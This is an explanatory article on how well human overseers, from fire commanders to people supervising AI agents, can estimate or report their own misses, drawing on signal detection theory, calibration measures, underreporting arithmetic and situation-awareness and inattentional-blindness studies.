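# How accurately human overseers can report what they failed to notice

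## What it means to report a miss

Human oversight means assigning people to watch a process or system and step in when something goes wrong. Control-room operators and ward nurses do this work, as does a programmer supervising an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps with little direction. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor what the system does and produces, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Gaube and colleagues judge how effective oversight is by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

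A miss is a signal, event or error that was present but that the overseer did not detect. After an accident, and often in routine reviews, someone asks the overseer what went wrong and what they failed to notice. The answers are easy to collect and are sometimes the only evidence available, but people cannot list what they never noticed. The psychologist David Dunning, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Know Thy Self*, treats it as true by definition that people are unaware of the range of things they are unaware of. He and Deanna Caputo ended a 2005 paper on errors of omission with a joke about this. They wrote that there were bound to be improvements to the study that they had failed to identify, and "We concede at this point that we do not know of them." The British Psychological Society reprinted the joke.

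The joke does show self-knowledge, because Caputo and Dunning were willing to say that they had overlooked some flaws even though they could not name one. "What did you miss?" can be a request for an item report, which names the particular things missed, or for a rate estimate, which gives their number or share. A proofreader who has just finished a manuscript cannot point to a typing error she overlooked, because she would have corrected any error she knew about. But she may correctly estimate, from years of corrections, that she misses about one error in ten. An item report is possible only after something exposes the miss, such as a complaint, a crash or a second look. In a preliminary study of 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users accepted plausible output from AI agents without evaluating it thoroughly and recognised these lapses only in retrospect.

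### Four outcomes and a base rate

The vocabulary for misses comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty. Heeger explains it in *Signal Detection Theory*, his New York University lecture notes, with the example of a radiologist looking for a tumour in a CT scan. The doctor makes a hit by reporting a tumour that is there, and a miss by saying there is none when there is one. Reporting a tumour in a healthy patient is a false alarm, and correctly finding none is a correct rejection.

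A hypothetical overseer checks 1,000 items, 20 of which are faulty. She catches 70% of the faulty items and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty items | Sound items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer flags the item | 14 hits | 49 false alarms | 63 |
| Overseer passes the item | 6 misses | 931 correct rejections | 937 |

Of the 937 items she passes, 6 are misses, or 0.64%. If she says "I saw nothing wrong" about each item she passes, and her manager takes this to mean that the item is sound, the manager will be right more than 99% of the time. Yet she has missed 6 of the 20 faults, or 30%. The two percentages differ because the first divides the misses by all the items she passed, the second divides them by all the faults, and faults are rare. If 200 of the thousand items were faulty and her skill were the same, she would still miss 30% of the faults, but 7.3% of the items she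 passed would be faulty.

Overall accuracy is no better a guide. The overseer decides correctly on 945 of the 1,000 items, but somebody who passed everything without looking would be correct on 980.

A miss rate of 30% also doesn't show why she misses things. She may find it hard to tell faulty items from sound ones, or she may see the signs but want more evidence before she speaks up. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Sensitivity is how well a person tells signal from no signal, and response bias is a general readiness to say yes or no, whatever the evidence. Heeger imagines two equally trained doctors looking at the same scan. One fears missing an early diagnosis and readily says "tumour", while the other worries about needless surgery and holds back. They differ in their criterion, which is the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes.

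Given a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate FA, both quantities can be calculated. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, set out the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here d′ ("d-prime") measures sensitivity and c measures bias. The value of c is positive for a conservative observer, who leans towards "no", and negative for a liberal one, who leans towards "yes". The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher rates become positive and lower rates negative. The simple version of the theory assumes that evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for items with a signal and one for items without.

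The invented overseer has a d′ of about 2.17 and a c of about 0.56, so she is conservative about reporting faults. If she kept the same sensitivity but dropped the bias, she would catch 86% of the faults and raise false alarms on 14% of the sound items. Her misses would fall from six to about three, and her false alarms would rise from 49 to about 136. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with a needless check.

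Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the distinction to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. They define response bias as the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence for one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies of AI-assisted decisions mostly measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, which do not show whether the system's design has moved the user's threshold.

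### Confidence and calibration

Overseers rarely say only "fine" or "faulty". They say how sure they are, and an auditor would like to know what that is worth. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions of rain average 60% and who sees rain on 60% of days over the long run. To put a number on calibration, a researcher sorts a person's judgments into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with the share of its judgments that were correct:

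C = (1/N) Σ Nⱼ (fⱼ − c̄ⱼ)²

N is the number of judgments, Nⱼ is the number in group j, fⱼ is the confidence stated in that group, and c̄ⱼ is the share of the group's judgments that were correct. A perfectly calibrated person scores zero.

A good calibration score doesn't show that an overseer can tell which faults she missed. If the invented overseer declares herself 99% sure of every item she passes, she is almost perfectly calibrated on those items, since 99.4% of them are sound. But she has still missed 30% of the faults, and her confidence doesn't indicate which items they were. For that, she would have to be less sure about the six faulty items than about the other 931. Fleming and Lau describe an imaginary quiz-taker who gets 60% of her answers right, and who gives 90% confidence to each correct answer and 80% to each wrong one. She is badly overconfident, but her ratings separate right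 answers from wrong ones, so they would be far more useful than a uniform 99% to someone deciding which items to check again. The dangerous case is a fault that an overseer passes with high confidence. Fleming and Lau call any confident error a "type 2 false alarm", because the person has misjudged their own performance.

Researchers can also measure calibration with a single question. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* describes both methods, which are asking for confidence after every response and asking once what percentage the person got right. Somebody who believes they got 75% correct, and did, is calibrated. The single question produces an estimated rate and is quick enough to ask a working overseer at the end of a shift. Fleming and Lau object that such one-off ratings cannot separate two sources of error. An overseer who puts her miss rate at 10% when it is 30%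 may be reluctant to rate herself badly, or she may have no idea how she is doing. Telling these apart requires many judgments, each with its own confidence rating and its own check.

### From a miss to a report

Item reports lose misses on the way. Let M be the number of misses. For one of them to appear in the overseer's account, the overseer must later recognise it as a miss, remember it when somebody asks, and disclose it. Call the share recognised a, the share of those remembered k, and the share of those disclosed d. Then:

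reported misses = M × a × k × d

Suppose that 100 misses occur on one ward, and that staff recognise 30% of them, remember half of those and disclose 60% of what they remember. They would file 9 reports. A second ward with only 20 misses would also produce 9 reports if its staff recognised 75% of them, remembered 75% of those and disclosed 80% of what they remembered. From the reports alone, a manager could not tell whether a ward had five times as many misses or staff who were better at recognising, remembering and admitting them. Similarly, if reports double over time, it may mean that misses have doubled or that staff have become twice as likely to disclose the misses they remember. If nobody recognises any misses, there will be no reports, however many misses occur.

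Epidemiologists have used this arithmetic for years, because health agencies learn of only some infections. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms seek care and 55% of those who seek care enter the official count. Dividing the official count by each share in turn recovers the true number, so 1,000 reported cases become about 1,800 patients in care, 3,000 people with symptoms and 3,300 infections. *The burden of legionnaires’ disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* uses a chain even closer to the one for overseers, in which a patient must seek care, receive the right diagnosis and enter the surveillance system.

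Working backwards in this way is only as accurate as the shares used, and those have to come from a source other than the reports. Gibbons and colleagues describe community studies in which researchers look for infections directly, with questionnaires and biological samples. They also found that the correction factors varied between diseases and between countries, so a factor from one setting may not fit another. *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario* used a range of plausible values for each step instead of a single figure. The same can be done for the wards. If a manager knows only that a is between 0.3 and 0.75, k between 0.5 and 0.75, and d between 0.6 and 0.8, then nine reports could mean anywhere from 20 to 100 misses.

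The formula also makes reports look more reliable than they are, for two reasons. It leaves out mistaken reports, in which a person reports a miss that never happened. It also treats all misses alike, although people are probably more likely to recognise and remember the serious ones. Whether people disclose a miss also depends on the event. The US Federal Aviation Administration funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme through which pilots, controllers and others report incidents. The agency lists perceived severity, motivation and not knowing about the scheme among the things that influence whether somebody files a report. It concludes that the reports can be very effective for identifying hazards, but that analysts should not generally use them to work out distributions or trends.

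### Checking the account

Testing an overseer's account requires an independent record, meaning evidence of what happened that does not depend on that account, such as a log, a video or an EEG trace (a recording of the brain's electrical activity). Questioning the overseer more closely cannot reveal the size of M or of any of the shares. Even experienced people's accounts need an independent check. The FAA notes that senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in clear-air turbulence often differ considerably from the flight data recorder's figure.

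The record has to show which items were faulty, including among those the overseer passed. In Heeger's imagined test of a doctor, all 1,000 scans come from patients who have had surgery, so biopsies show who had a tumour, even among patients the doctor would have sent home. An auditor who re-examined only the 63 items that the invented overseer flagged would find 14 faults and 49 sound items, but none of her six misses, which are all among the 937 items she passed. A random sample of 100 of those 937 would contain no misses about half the time. This is one reason auditors plant known errors in the work or have a second person review it.

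To measure sensitivity, an auditor also needs the cases in which nothing was wrong. Heeger describes a Boston commission that reviewed 10,000 medical cases and found 100 that doctors had handled very badly, only 20 of which led to a lawsuit. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others concluded that patients sued too seldom. Heeger replies that they counted only hits and misses, and that if patients had also sued in 9,000 of the other 9,900 cases, the courts would have faced too many unwarranted lawsuits.

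The timing of an overseer's report also matters. Before the task there are no misses to list, so a prediction ("I'll catch most of them") can only be an estimate of a rate. During the task an overseer can rate each decision as she makes it, which requires little memory. *Building worlds of your own* describes this as one of the most common methods in the laboratory. Psychologists call these ratings retrospective because they come after the decision, even if only by moments, but they are different from an account given at the end of a shift or after an accident.

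By then the overseer may have learned of misses from their consequences, so item reports become possible, and all three shares in the formula apply. Response bias also returns, now in overseers' answers about themselves. "Did you notice anything unusual?" is a yes/no question, and Nartker and colleagues point out that anyone answering it must set a criterion. People who saw something may still answer "no" because they doubt that it counts as unusual, or fear that a "yes" will suggest they were neglecting their assigned task.

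Estimates of rates made long after the events need checking just as much. A volume from the National Academies Press examined a NASA survey that asked pilots about their flying over the previous 60 days. Some reported between 300 and 650 flights, though even 150 to 200 was unlikely for airline pilots, given the legal limits on their hours and airline scheduling. These pilots were counting their own flights, which they had almost certainly noticed.

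## Fire commanders rating their own awareness

The fire officer in charge of a large incident, called the incident commander, sees only part of it. The commander still has to know where each crew is working, where the fire and smoke are heading, whether anybody is missing, how much water is available and what the crews are reporting over the radio. All of this keeps changing, so a report that was correct ten minutes ago may now be wrong. Psychologists use the term situation awareness for knowledge of what is happening around a person, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

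Fire commanders are overseers for much of an incident. *Unified command?* (Wolbers, 2024) reviews field studies in which most commanders gave very few orders and tended to react to problems as they arose. They concentrated on following events so they could monitor other people's work and intervene only when they had to.

For his own experiment, Wolbers scripted a fire with many details a commander could overlook. It starts in a garage inside an industrial building and spreads to a laundry and a car repair shop. An illegal ecstasy laboratory at the back of the laundry then explodes, part of the building collapses and a firefighter goes missing. Clues to the laboratory appear before and after the collapse, including reports of blue barrels, chemical equipment and tampering with the electrical wiring. A commander busy deciding whether to ventilate the building could easily hear about the wiring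 and miss its significance.

Messages get lost in several ways. A report may never arrive, because the channel is busy or the sender told somebody else. It may arrive while the commander is listening to another crew. Or the commander may hear it, doubt it, and forget it before a second clue could show why it mattered. An observer with a recording of the radio traffic could count all of these as misses, but the commander could recall only the last kind.

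The most direct test of a commander's account would be to record the message traffic, count the messages the commander missed and ask the commander to estimate that number. The British and Dutch studies of commanders' awareness instead asked commanders questions about the incident and compared their confidence with their answers.

### How QASA works

Researchers at the University of Gloucestershire developed the method used in both sets of studies, Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA). *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)* (Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues, 2018) uses the method to score actual awareness, perceived awareness and bias separately.

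The researchers first write a script of an incident, which serves as the independent record, and then write true and false statements about the incident. Sallis (2015), in *How does bias / scope influence the operational outcome*, wrote 12 of each for a simulated fire in 2012 and 14 of each for another in 2013. Some statements concern plain facts, such as whether people outside a print shop are blocking access to the laundry next door. Others require the commander to interpret the facts (for example, whether the changed colour of the smoke means that the fire is getting worse) or to predict what will happen next.

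The commander marks each statement true or false and adds a confidence rating, which in Wolbers's version runs from 1 to 5. Signal detection theory counts accepting a true statement as a hit, rejecting a true statement as a miss, and accepting a false statement as a false alarm. Actual awareness is the commander's sensitivity, or ability to tell true statements from false ones, and perceived awareness comes from the confidence ratings. The bias score shows whether the commander tends to answer "true" or "false".

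Two invented commanders, each answering 24 statements, show why the method needs more than a count of correct answers.

| | Commander A | Commander B |
|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted (hits) | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| True statements rejected (misses) | 4 | 1 |
| False statements accepted (false alarms) | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Correct answers | 19 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.81 | 1.81 |
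| Bias, c | +0.48 | −0.48 |

Both commanders get 19 answers right and have the same sensitivity, but A rejected four things that were happening and B accepted four that were not. If both gave nearly every answer a confidence of 5, their perceived awareness would also be equally high, and only the bias score would show the difference between them.

The table uses d′ and c because their formulas are simple. Those formulas assume that the two underlying bell curves have equal widths. Edgar and colleagues doubt that this is usually true, and they generally use alternative measures that don't require it.

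Commander A's misses follow from how the model treats information. Each item has what Edgar and colleagues call a representation strength, and the commander accepts an item as true if its strength exceeds a threshold. True items tend to be stronger than false ones, but their strengths overlap. Inattention or disbelief can weaken a true item, such as a radio message that the commander half heard while talking to a crew. Expectation can strengthen a false one, such as a rumour that fits what the commander already thought. A commander with a low threshold would accept both, while one with a high threshold rejects both and later answers "false" to a statement about the radio message.

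Sallis describes the conservative pattern as tunnelling on a narrow band of information. At the liberal end, he sees a risk of "butterfly syndrome", in which irrelevant details attract as much attention as important ones. The answers alone do not establish either pattern of attention, because somebody who rejects a true statement may never have seen the event, may have seen it and forgotten it, or may answer "false" when unsure. Edgar and colleagues add that a commander can accept information as true and still ignore it as irrelevant. They also note that the bias score can change while the threshold stays the same. If a commander's expectations fit the incident, true items seem more convincing and more of them pass that threshold.

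Selective attention can also be useful. Edgar and colleagues cite a study in which air traffic controllers paid less attention to less important information as their workload rose, and other work suggesting that experience makes people better at choosing what to attend to. A commander who ignores a routine update to listen for a missing firefighter is probably right to do so, even though they miss a message.

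### Five studies in Gloucestershire and Avon

In the first of the five studies in Sallis's thesis, firefighters took part in a breathing apparatus exercise, in which crews search a building in poor visibility along a fixed guide line. Most scored high on actual awareness, but they differed in bias. Some pairs, much like the two invented commanders, had similar knowledge but very different patterns of error.

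The next two were table-top exercises about a house fire and a factory fire. Actual awareness was again high in both. Firefighters who were confident in one exercise tended to be confident in the other, but their confidence did not correlate significantly with their actual awareness. Bias did not carry over from the house fire to the factory fire. Sallis suggests that the participants were more relaxed the second time because they knew the procedure, and that a person's usual bias emerges only under pressure. He proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needed a test.

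In the last two studies, which put participants under some pressure, incident commanders took charge of a complex simulated fire in 2012 and another in 2013 while their peers assessed them. Sallis, Catherwood and colleagues (2022) report the results for 19 commanders in *Situation awareness and habitual or resting bias*, and note that an officer could lose salary and status over a poor rating. Actual and perceived awareness were both high, but they were not significantly correlated in either year.

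The comparison across the two years is more revealing. The thesis gives these correlations between a commander's score in 2012 and the same commander's score in 2013:

| Score | Correlation between years | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Actual awareness | −.120 | .623 |
| Perceived awareness | .577 | .012 |
| Bias | .592 | .008 |

Commanders' actual awareness in 2012 did not predict their actual awareness in 2013, but how aware they felt was somewhat consistent between the two years. Together with the table-top results, this suggests that a commander who says "I had a good grasp of that one" is partly describing a general level of confidence, which would have been much the same after a different fire.

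Sallis and colleagues give a lower figure for the consistency of bias, .335 with a p-value of .046. The two publications probably use different coefficients. With 19 people, an ordinary correlation of .335 would have a p-value of about .16, while a Kendall's tau of .335 would have one of almost exactly .046. Tau compares rankings and is usually lower than an ordinary correlation on the same data. Both figures indicate that the commanders' bias was somewhat consistent, but 19 people are too few to estimate how consistent. The 95% confidence interval around the higher figure, .592, runs from about .19 to .82.

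The small sample also limits conclusions about how confidence relates to knowledge. With 19 people, a correlation must reach about .46 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The study had more than a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of .7, so it is fair evidence that confidence was not a close guide to awareness, but it could easily have missed a correlation of .3.

Measurement error makes a weak relation even harder to detect. If a commander knows enough to answer 80% of such statements correctly, chance alone would typically move the score on a particular set of 24 by about two answers in either direction. When most commanders score high, as these did, chance differences of that size could hide much of the real variation in what they knew. The near-zero correlation for actual awareness between the two years could therefore mean that awareness depends on the incident, or that 24 statements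 measure it crudely. High averages on both scores also do not show whether an individual commander's confidence is informative, because a group can be about as well informed as it believes it is while its most confident members are no better informed than the rest.

Sallis also interviewed 14 of the commanders 15 months after they had received feedback on their 2012 results. They believed that knowing their own bias was a first step towards changing it. This is another self-assessment, and finding out whether their errors had changed would require testing them on a new set of true and false statements.

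### A larger test in the Netherlands

Wolbers recruited 112 commanders from all 25 Dutch safety regions, with an average of more than nine years in command. They watched the warehouse fire in five videos, filmed from the viewpoint of a figure walking through the scene, and marked 15 statements after each one. He assigned 44 commanders to work alone. Another 34 could consult a colleague only between the video and the statements, and the remaining 34 could talk to a colleague throughout.

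The commanders who worked alone had the highest median score for actual awareness, 73.3 out of 100. The median was 69.6 for those who consulted after each video and 67.0 for those who talked continuously. On questions about what events meant, those who consulted after each video scored slightly higher than those who worked alone (76.6 against 75.3), and those who talked continuously again scored lowest, at 69.8.

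These results are preliminary, and the printed p-values do not match the test statistics. For overall awareness, Wolbers reports a p-value of .004, but the statistic he gives implies a far smaller one. Colleagues who confer are also likely to give similar answers, so 34 people in pairs provide less evidence than 34 people working separately. Even so, the pattern is a reason not to assume that a second overseer will notice what the first missed. Wolbers recommends that a second commander look over the scene before speaking to the first, and then concentrate on abnormal signals that the first may have missed.

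Perceived awareness did not differ significantly between the groups, and individual scores varied widely. Wolbers suggests this may show that commanders find it hard to judge their own awareness. The variation is weak evidence for that, because ratings should vary if the commanders' awareness does. A stronger test would compare each commander's perceived and actual scores, as Sallis did.

Wolbers also acknowledges that the score indicates how much of the scene a commander took in, but is a weaker indication of whether the commander missed the crucial signals. A statement about people standing outside the print shop counts as much as one about the barrels. Two commanders could both score 73 when one knows about the drug laboratory and the other, unaware of it, is about to send a crew in.

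The videos also gave participants no way to check something odd they had heard, which is one of a commander's main ways of avoiding a miss. At a real fire, an officer can walk round the building or call the crew back and ask. The participants answered on computers at home, so they all had a quiet room and the same information, but they faced few of the conditions in which messages usually get lost.

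### Playing the incident back

Researchers can check a commander's memory of a real fire against helmet camera footage. The Australian psychologists Mary Omodei and Jim McLennan helped develop a technique in which a firefighter wears a small camera during an incident, then watches the footage and describes what they were thinking at each point. The recording shows the scene from close to the wearer's viewpoint and picks up nearby speech, so it can help them recall details they would otherwise forget.

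Playback should improve an item report at two of the points where misses are lost. A commander can recognise from the soundtrack that a message went unanswered, and no longer has to remember it. But the camera follows the head, not the eyes, so a barrel can be in the middle of the picture without the commander having looked at it. Hindsight also interferes, because once the commander knows that the building exploded, the barrel looks important, and it is hard to say honestly whether it looked important before.

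For that reason, an investigator who wants to know how good unaided accounts are has to collect one before showing any footage. The investigator could also ask the commander to estimate how many messages went unnoticed, then have someone else count them from the recording. The British and Dutch studies lack this comparison. The count would need care, because a commander may have heard a message and chosen not to reply.

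### Pilots, controllers and other operators

Most research on situation awareness is about health workers, pilots, drivers and people in control rooms, and only a small part is about fire commanders. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of 14 earlier systematic reviews, covers more than 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. Two of the tools show the contrast between self-rating and testing especially well.

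The first is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART. After a task, operators rate the demands that it made on their attention (D), the attention they had available to supply (S) and how well they understood the situation (U). The usual formula combines the three:

SART score = U − (D − S)

An operator who rates understanding 6, demand 3 and supply 5 scores 8, without anyone checking what the operator knew about the situation. An operator who missed an alarm and never learned of it has no reason to lower any of the three ratings.

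The second tool is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which the engineer Mica Endsley devised for use in simulators. The experimenter freezes the simulation at moments the operator cannot predict and asks what is going on. A pilot might have to say where the other aircraft are, which of them is a threat and where it will be in a minute. The experimenter then checks the answers against the true state of the simulation, a step the first tool lacks. Endsley's model divides awareness into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next, and SAGAT has questions for each.

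If people could judge their own awareness, their self-ratings should rise and fall with their scores on question-based measures. Endsley tested this in a 2020 meta-analysis, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, some of the studies she collected found moderate correlations between SART self-ratings and the question-based measures, but most found no significant correlation. One study used the earlier version of QASA, which yields both an accuracy score and a confidence score. Operators who gave themselves higher SART ratings tended to be more confident but less accurate.

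Endsley concludes that self-ratings reflect how confident people are and how hard they are working, rather than what they know. The 2026 review largely agrees about confidence and also reports that outcomes affect the ratings. People who did well may rate their awareness highly even when it was poor, and those who did badly may underrate theirs. An overseer's account after an uneventful shift may be distorted in the same way, since most faults that cause no visible harm leave the overseer feeling that all went well.

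A disagreement between two measures does not show which one is wrong. Salmon observes in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* that researchers usually build a measure to fit a particular model of awareness. SAGAT follows Endsley's three levels, while SART treats awareness as a matter of attention and understanding, so the two might disagree because they measure different things. This objection matters in a debate about what awareness is, but it does little to support self-ratings as evidence about misses, because a miss is a failure to notice something that was actually there, and only the question-based measures check for that.

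In *Skilled and Unaware*, Hamilton, Mancuso and colleagues accept both kinds of measure, treating one as capturing what team members know about a situation and the other as capturing what they think they know. The second is worth having because what people think they know can affect what they do next. A commander who feels well informed has little reason to ask a crew for an update, while one who correctly senses a gap can try to fill it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* likewise reports that accurate judgments about one's own awareness help people choose better ways of monitoring and respond when automation fails.

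SAGAT is more useful for studying self-knowledge when operators also rate their confidence in each answer. *Prediction in Situation Awareness* (Sulistyawati, Wickens and Chui, 2011) applied this method to 16 military fighter pilots in simulated air combat. The pilots were least accurate, and most overconfident, when predicting what would happen next, a pattern that an average over all the questions would have hidden. Overconfidence in predictions is a problem for overseers because they have to act on what they expect a system to do.

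*Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that the awareness of people operating unmanned vehicles in an inspection task fell by about 20% as workload increased. Overseers are therefore likely to miss the most when they are busiest, which is also when they have the least attention to spare for noticing that they missed something.

### How much the awareness scores are worth

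Testing people's knowledge is a sounder check than asking how aware they felt, but researchers disagree about how much the tests reveal. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) compared SAGAT with the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which puts questions to operators while they work and leaves their displays visible. She examined, among other things, whether awareness scores predict how well people perform. Responding to an earlier online version of her review, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) objected to the way she selected results in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*.

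Endsley scored a paper 1 if any of its awareness measures had a statistically significant positive correlation with any of its performance measures, 0.5 if its best result was only marginally significant, and 0 if it had neither. To find the average strength of the relation, she used only the significant and marginal correlations. She made both choices because not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. A pilot's knowledge of nearby traffic, for instance, may have no bearing on how smoothly the pilot lands. Most studies also include few performance measures, so they may lack one that a given kind of awareness could predict.

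Bakdash and colleagues accept that awareness will not predict everything. Their complaint is that Endsley let the results decide which comparisons were relevant. If a correlation counts only when it is significant, the theory can hardly fail. The number of comparisons matters as well. Let δ be the chance that a single test gives a significant result. The chance that at least one of k independent tests does so is:

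P = 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ

Suppose the true correlation is .29 and a study has 24 participants, the median in the papers that Bakdash and colleagues re-examined. A single test has a 41% chance of reaching significance. With three tests, also the median, the chance that at least one is significant is 79%. Reporting more correlations can by itself make a paper more likely to earn the full score.

Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of Endsley's papers and collected all 241 correlations that the papers reported in detail. Her rule would have discarded 124 of them. The average was .46 for her filtered results and .29 for all the reported correlations. Even the lower figure may be too high, since 14 of the papers mentioned a total of 139 further results without giving usable numbers, usually because they were not significant. However, Bakdash and colleagues checked her method only on papers she had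 selected and did not search the literature themselves.

Bakdash and several co-authors did search the literature for a later, broader meta-analysis, and found 678 correlations in 77 papers. The average was .26, with a plausible range for individual results from −.15 to .60. A correlation of .26 means awareness scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance. A separate meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), also found a positive relation, which it describes as moderate. An auditor could not use any of these averages to work out an overseer's miss rate from an awareness score, because someone may know exactly what is happening but react too slowly, or know rather little and be lucky.

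This criticism concerns the link between awareness and performance, and Bakdash and colleagues did not examine Endsley's separate finding that self-ratings diverge from tested knowledge. But their warning against treating a non-significant result as proof of no relation applies here too, because much of the evidence for divergence consists of non-significant correlations. In a study of 24 people, a true correlation of .7 would nearly always reach significance, while one of .29 would fail to more often than not. The evidence is therefore strong enough to reject a close link between self-ratings and knowledge, but it does not rule out a weak one.

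Another worry is that the evidence in favour of SAGAT comes from reviews by its inventor. *Measuring Situation Awareness* raises this concern but notes that the reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers. SAGAT detected the difference the experimenters expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, though that figure could be inflated if studies in which SAGAT works are more likely to be published. The 2026 review still recommends SAGAT as the best current practice.

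SAGAT is hard to use in practice. Experts have to write new questions for each situation, and a badly chosen set will measure the wrong knowledge. The questions may also prompt people to recall things they would not otherwise have thought about, although the available evidence suggests that the pauses for questions do not themselves harm performance or add to workload. Because the method requires stopping events while people answer, a trainer can ask a commander where the crews are during a simulated warehouse fire, but not during a real one. One of the reviews covered by *Measuring Situation Awareness* found that only 12% of its studies had taken place in real-life settings.

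## Laboratory observers who say they saw nothing

The fire commanders answered questions about a whole incident. In laboratory experiments on attention, the experimenter usually puts a single object in plain view and then asks whether the participant noticed it. The experimenter knows the object was there, so every "no" counts as a miss.

In the best-known of these experiments, by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris (1999), viewers watched a video of two teams passing basketballs and counted one team's passes. After about 50 seconds, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game. Of the 192 viewers, 46% missed the intruder, according to Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* The miss rate was 56% for the gorilla and 35% for the woman. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which Hults, Ding and colleagues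 (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, define as failing to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while concentrating on a task.

Experimenters ask viewers after the video whether they noticed the gorilla, and have traditionally taken a "no" to mean that the viewer was not aware of it at all. Investigators ask overseers roughly the same kind of yes-or-no question after an accident. But response bias or forgetting could also produce a "no". Experimenters have rarely put the question to people whose video contained nothing unusual, so they could not tell how readily people say "yes" anyway. They can also get only one useful answer from each person, because people expect surprises once they have heard the question.

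### Five experiments with follow-up questions

Nartker and colleagues tried to find out how much people had seen when they said they saw nothing. They recruited more than 25,000 people online and analysed data from about 19,000, after excluding the rest for reasons such as poor performance on the main task.

In the first three experiments, a cross flashed on the screen for a fifth of a second and participants judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a coloured line appeared with the cross, near the edge of the display. Participants then said whether they had noticed anything unusual that was not there on previous trials. Whatever they answered, they next read that the display had contained an extra line and had to choose which side it was on or, in the second experiment, whether it was red or blue, guessing if they didn't know.

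People who saw nothing can only guess, so they should get about half of these questions right. In the first experiment, 107 of 374 people said they had noticed nothing, yet 68 of the 107 picked the correct side. If all 107 had been guessing, they would often have given 57 or 58 correct answers, but very rarely 68.

The last two experiments used a longer task, more like the basketball video. Black and white squares moved inside a grey rectangle for 17 seconds while participants counted how often the squares of one colour bounced off its sides. On the third trial, a circle or triangle crossed the display and stayed in view for five seconds. Participants said whether they had noticed something new, then gave its colour, shape and side, again guessing if necessary.

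The table gives the follow-up question results for people who were shown an extra object but said they had noticed nothing. A d′ of 0 means pure guessing.

| Experiment | People analysed | Extra object | Noticed nothing | d′ on follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 374 | Red line, 0.2 seconds | 28.6% | Side 0.51 |
| 2 | 1,261 | Red or blue line, 0.2 seconds | 27.7% | Colour 0.38 |
| 3 | 5,296 | Red line, 0.2 seconds | 30.9% | Side 0.34 (most confident people only) |
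| 4 | 1,278 | Black or white shape, 5 seconds | 57.3% | Colour 0.82, shape 0.21, side 0.07 |
| 5 | 10,830 | Orange or green shape, 5 seconds | 29.0% | Colour 0.12, shape 0.23, side 0.03 |

All of these scores are reliably above zero except the side scores in the last two experiments, in which everything on the screen was moving.

The high colour score in experiment 4 is misleading. Participants missed 29% of objects that matched the squares they were counting, but 87% of those in the other colour. Someone who counted white squares and noticed nothing could reason that a white object would have caught their eye, so the object must have been black. That guess would be right about three times in four. In experiment 5, everyone counted white squares and the extra object was orange or green, which people had missed equally often in a pilot test. The colour score fell to 0.12, which corresponds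 to about 52% correct for a person who favours neither colour.

Experiment 3 tested whether the correct answers came only from people who were unsure of their "no". The score for the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing corresponds to about 60% correct. The 601 people who chose the next level of confidence were right about 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Surprisingly, the most certain people did better, although a gap of that size could be due to chance. The wording of the question may also have contributed, since someone who saw the red line but did not consider it unusual could confidently answer "no".

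### Reluctance to say yes

In experiments 2, 4 and 5, Nartker and colleagues left out the extra object for a quarter to a third of the participants and still asked whether they had noticed anything. These control trials provide the missing false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate sensitivity and response bias. The last column of the table below shows the estimated number of people who would have missed the object if they had kept the same sensitivity but had no bias towards yes or no.

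| Experiment | "Yes", object present | "Yes", nothing there | d′ | Bias, c | Missed | Missed without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 11% | 1.81 | 0.31 | 28% | 18% |
| 4 | 43% | 6% | 1.33 | 0.85 | 57% | 25% |
| 5 | 71% | 7% | 2.01 | 0.45 | 29% | 16% |

(Nartker and colleagues do not print the 11%, but their values of d′ and c imply it.)

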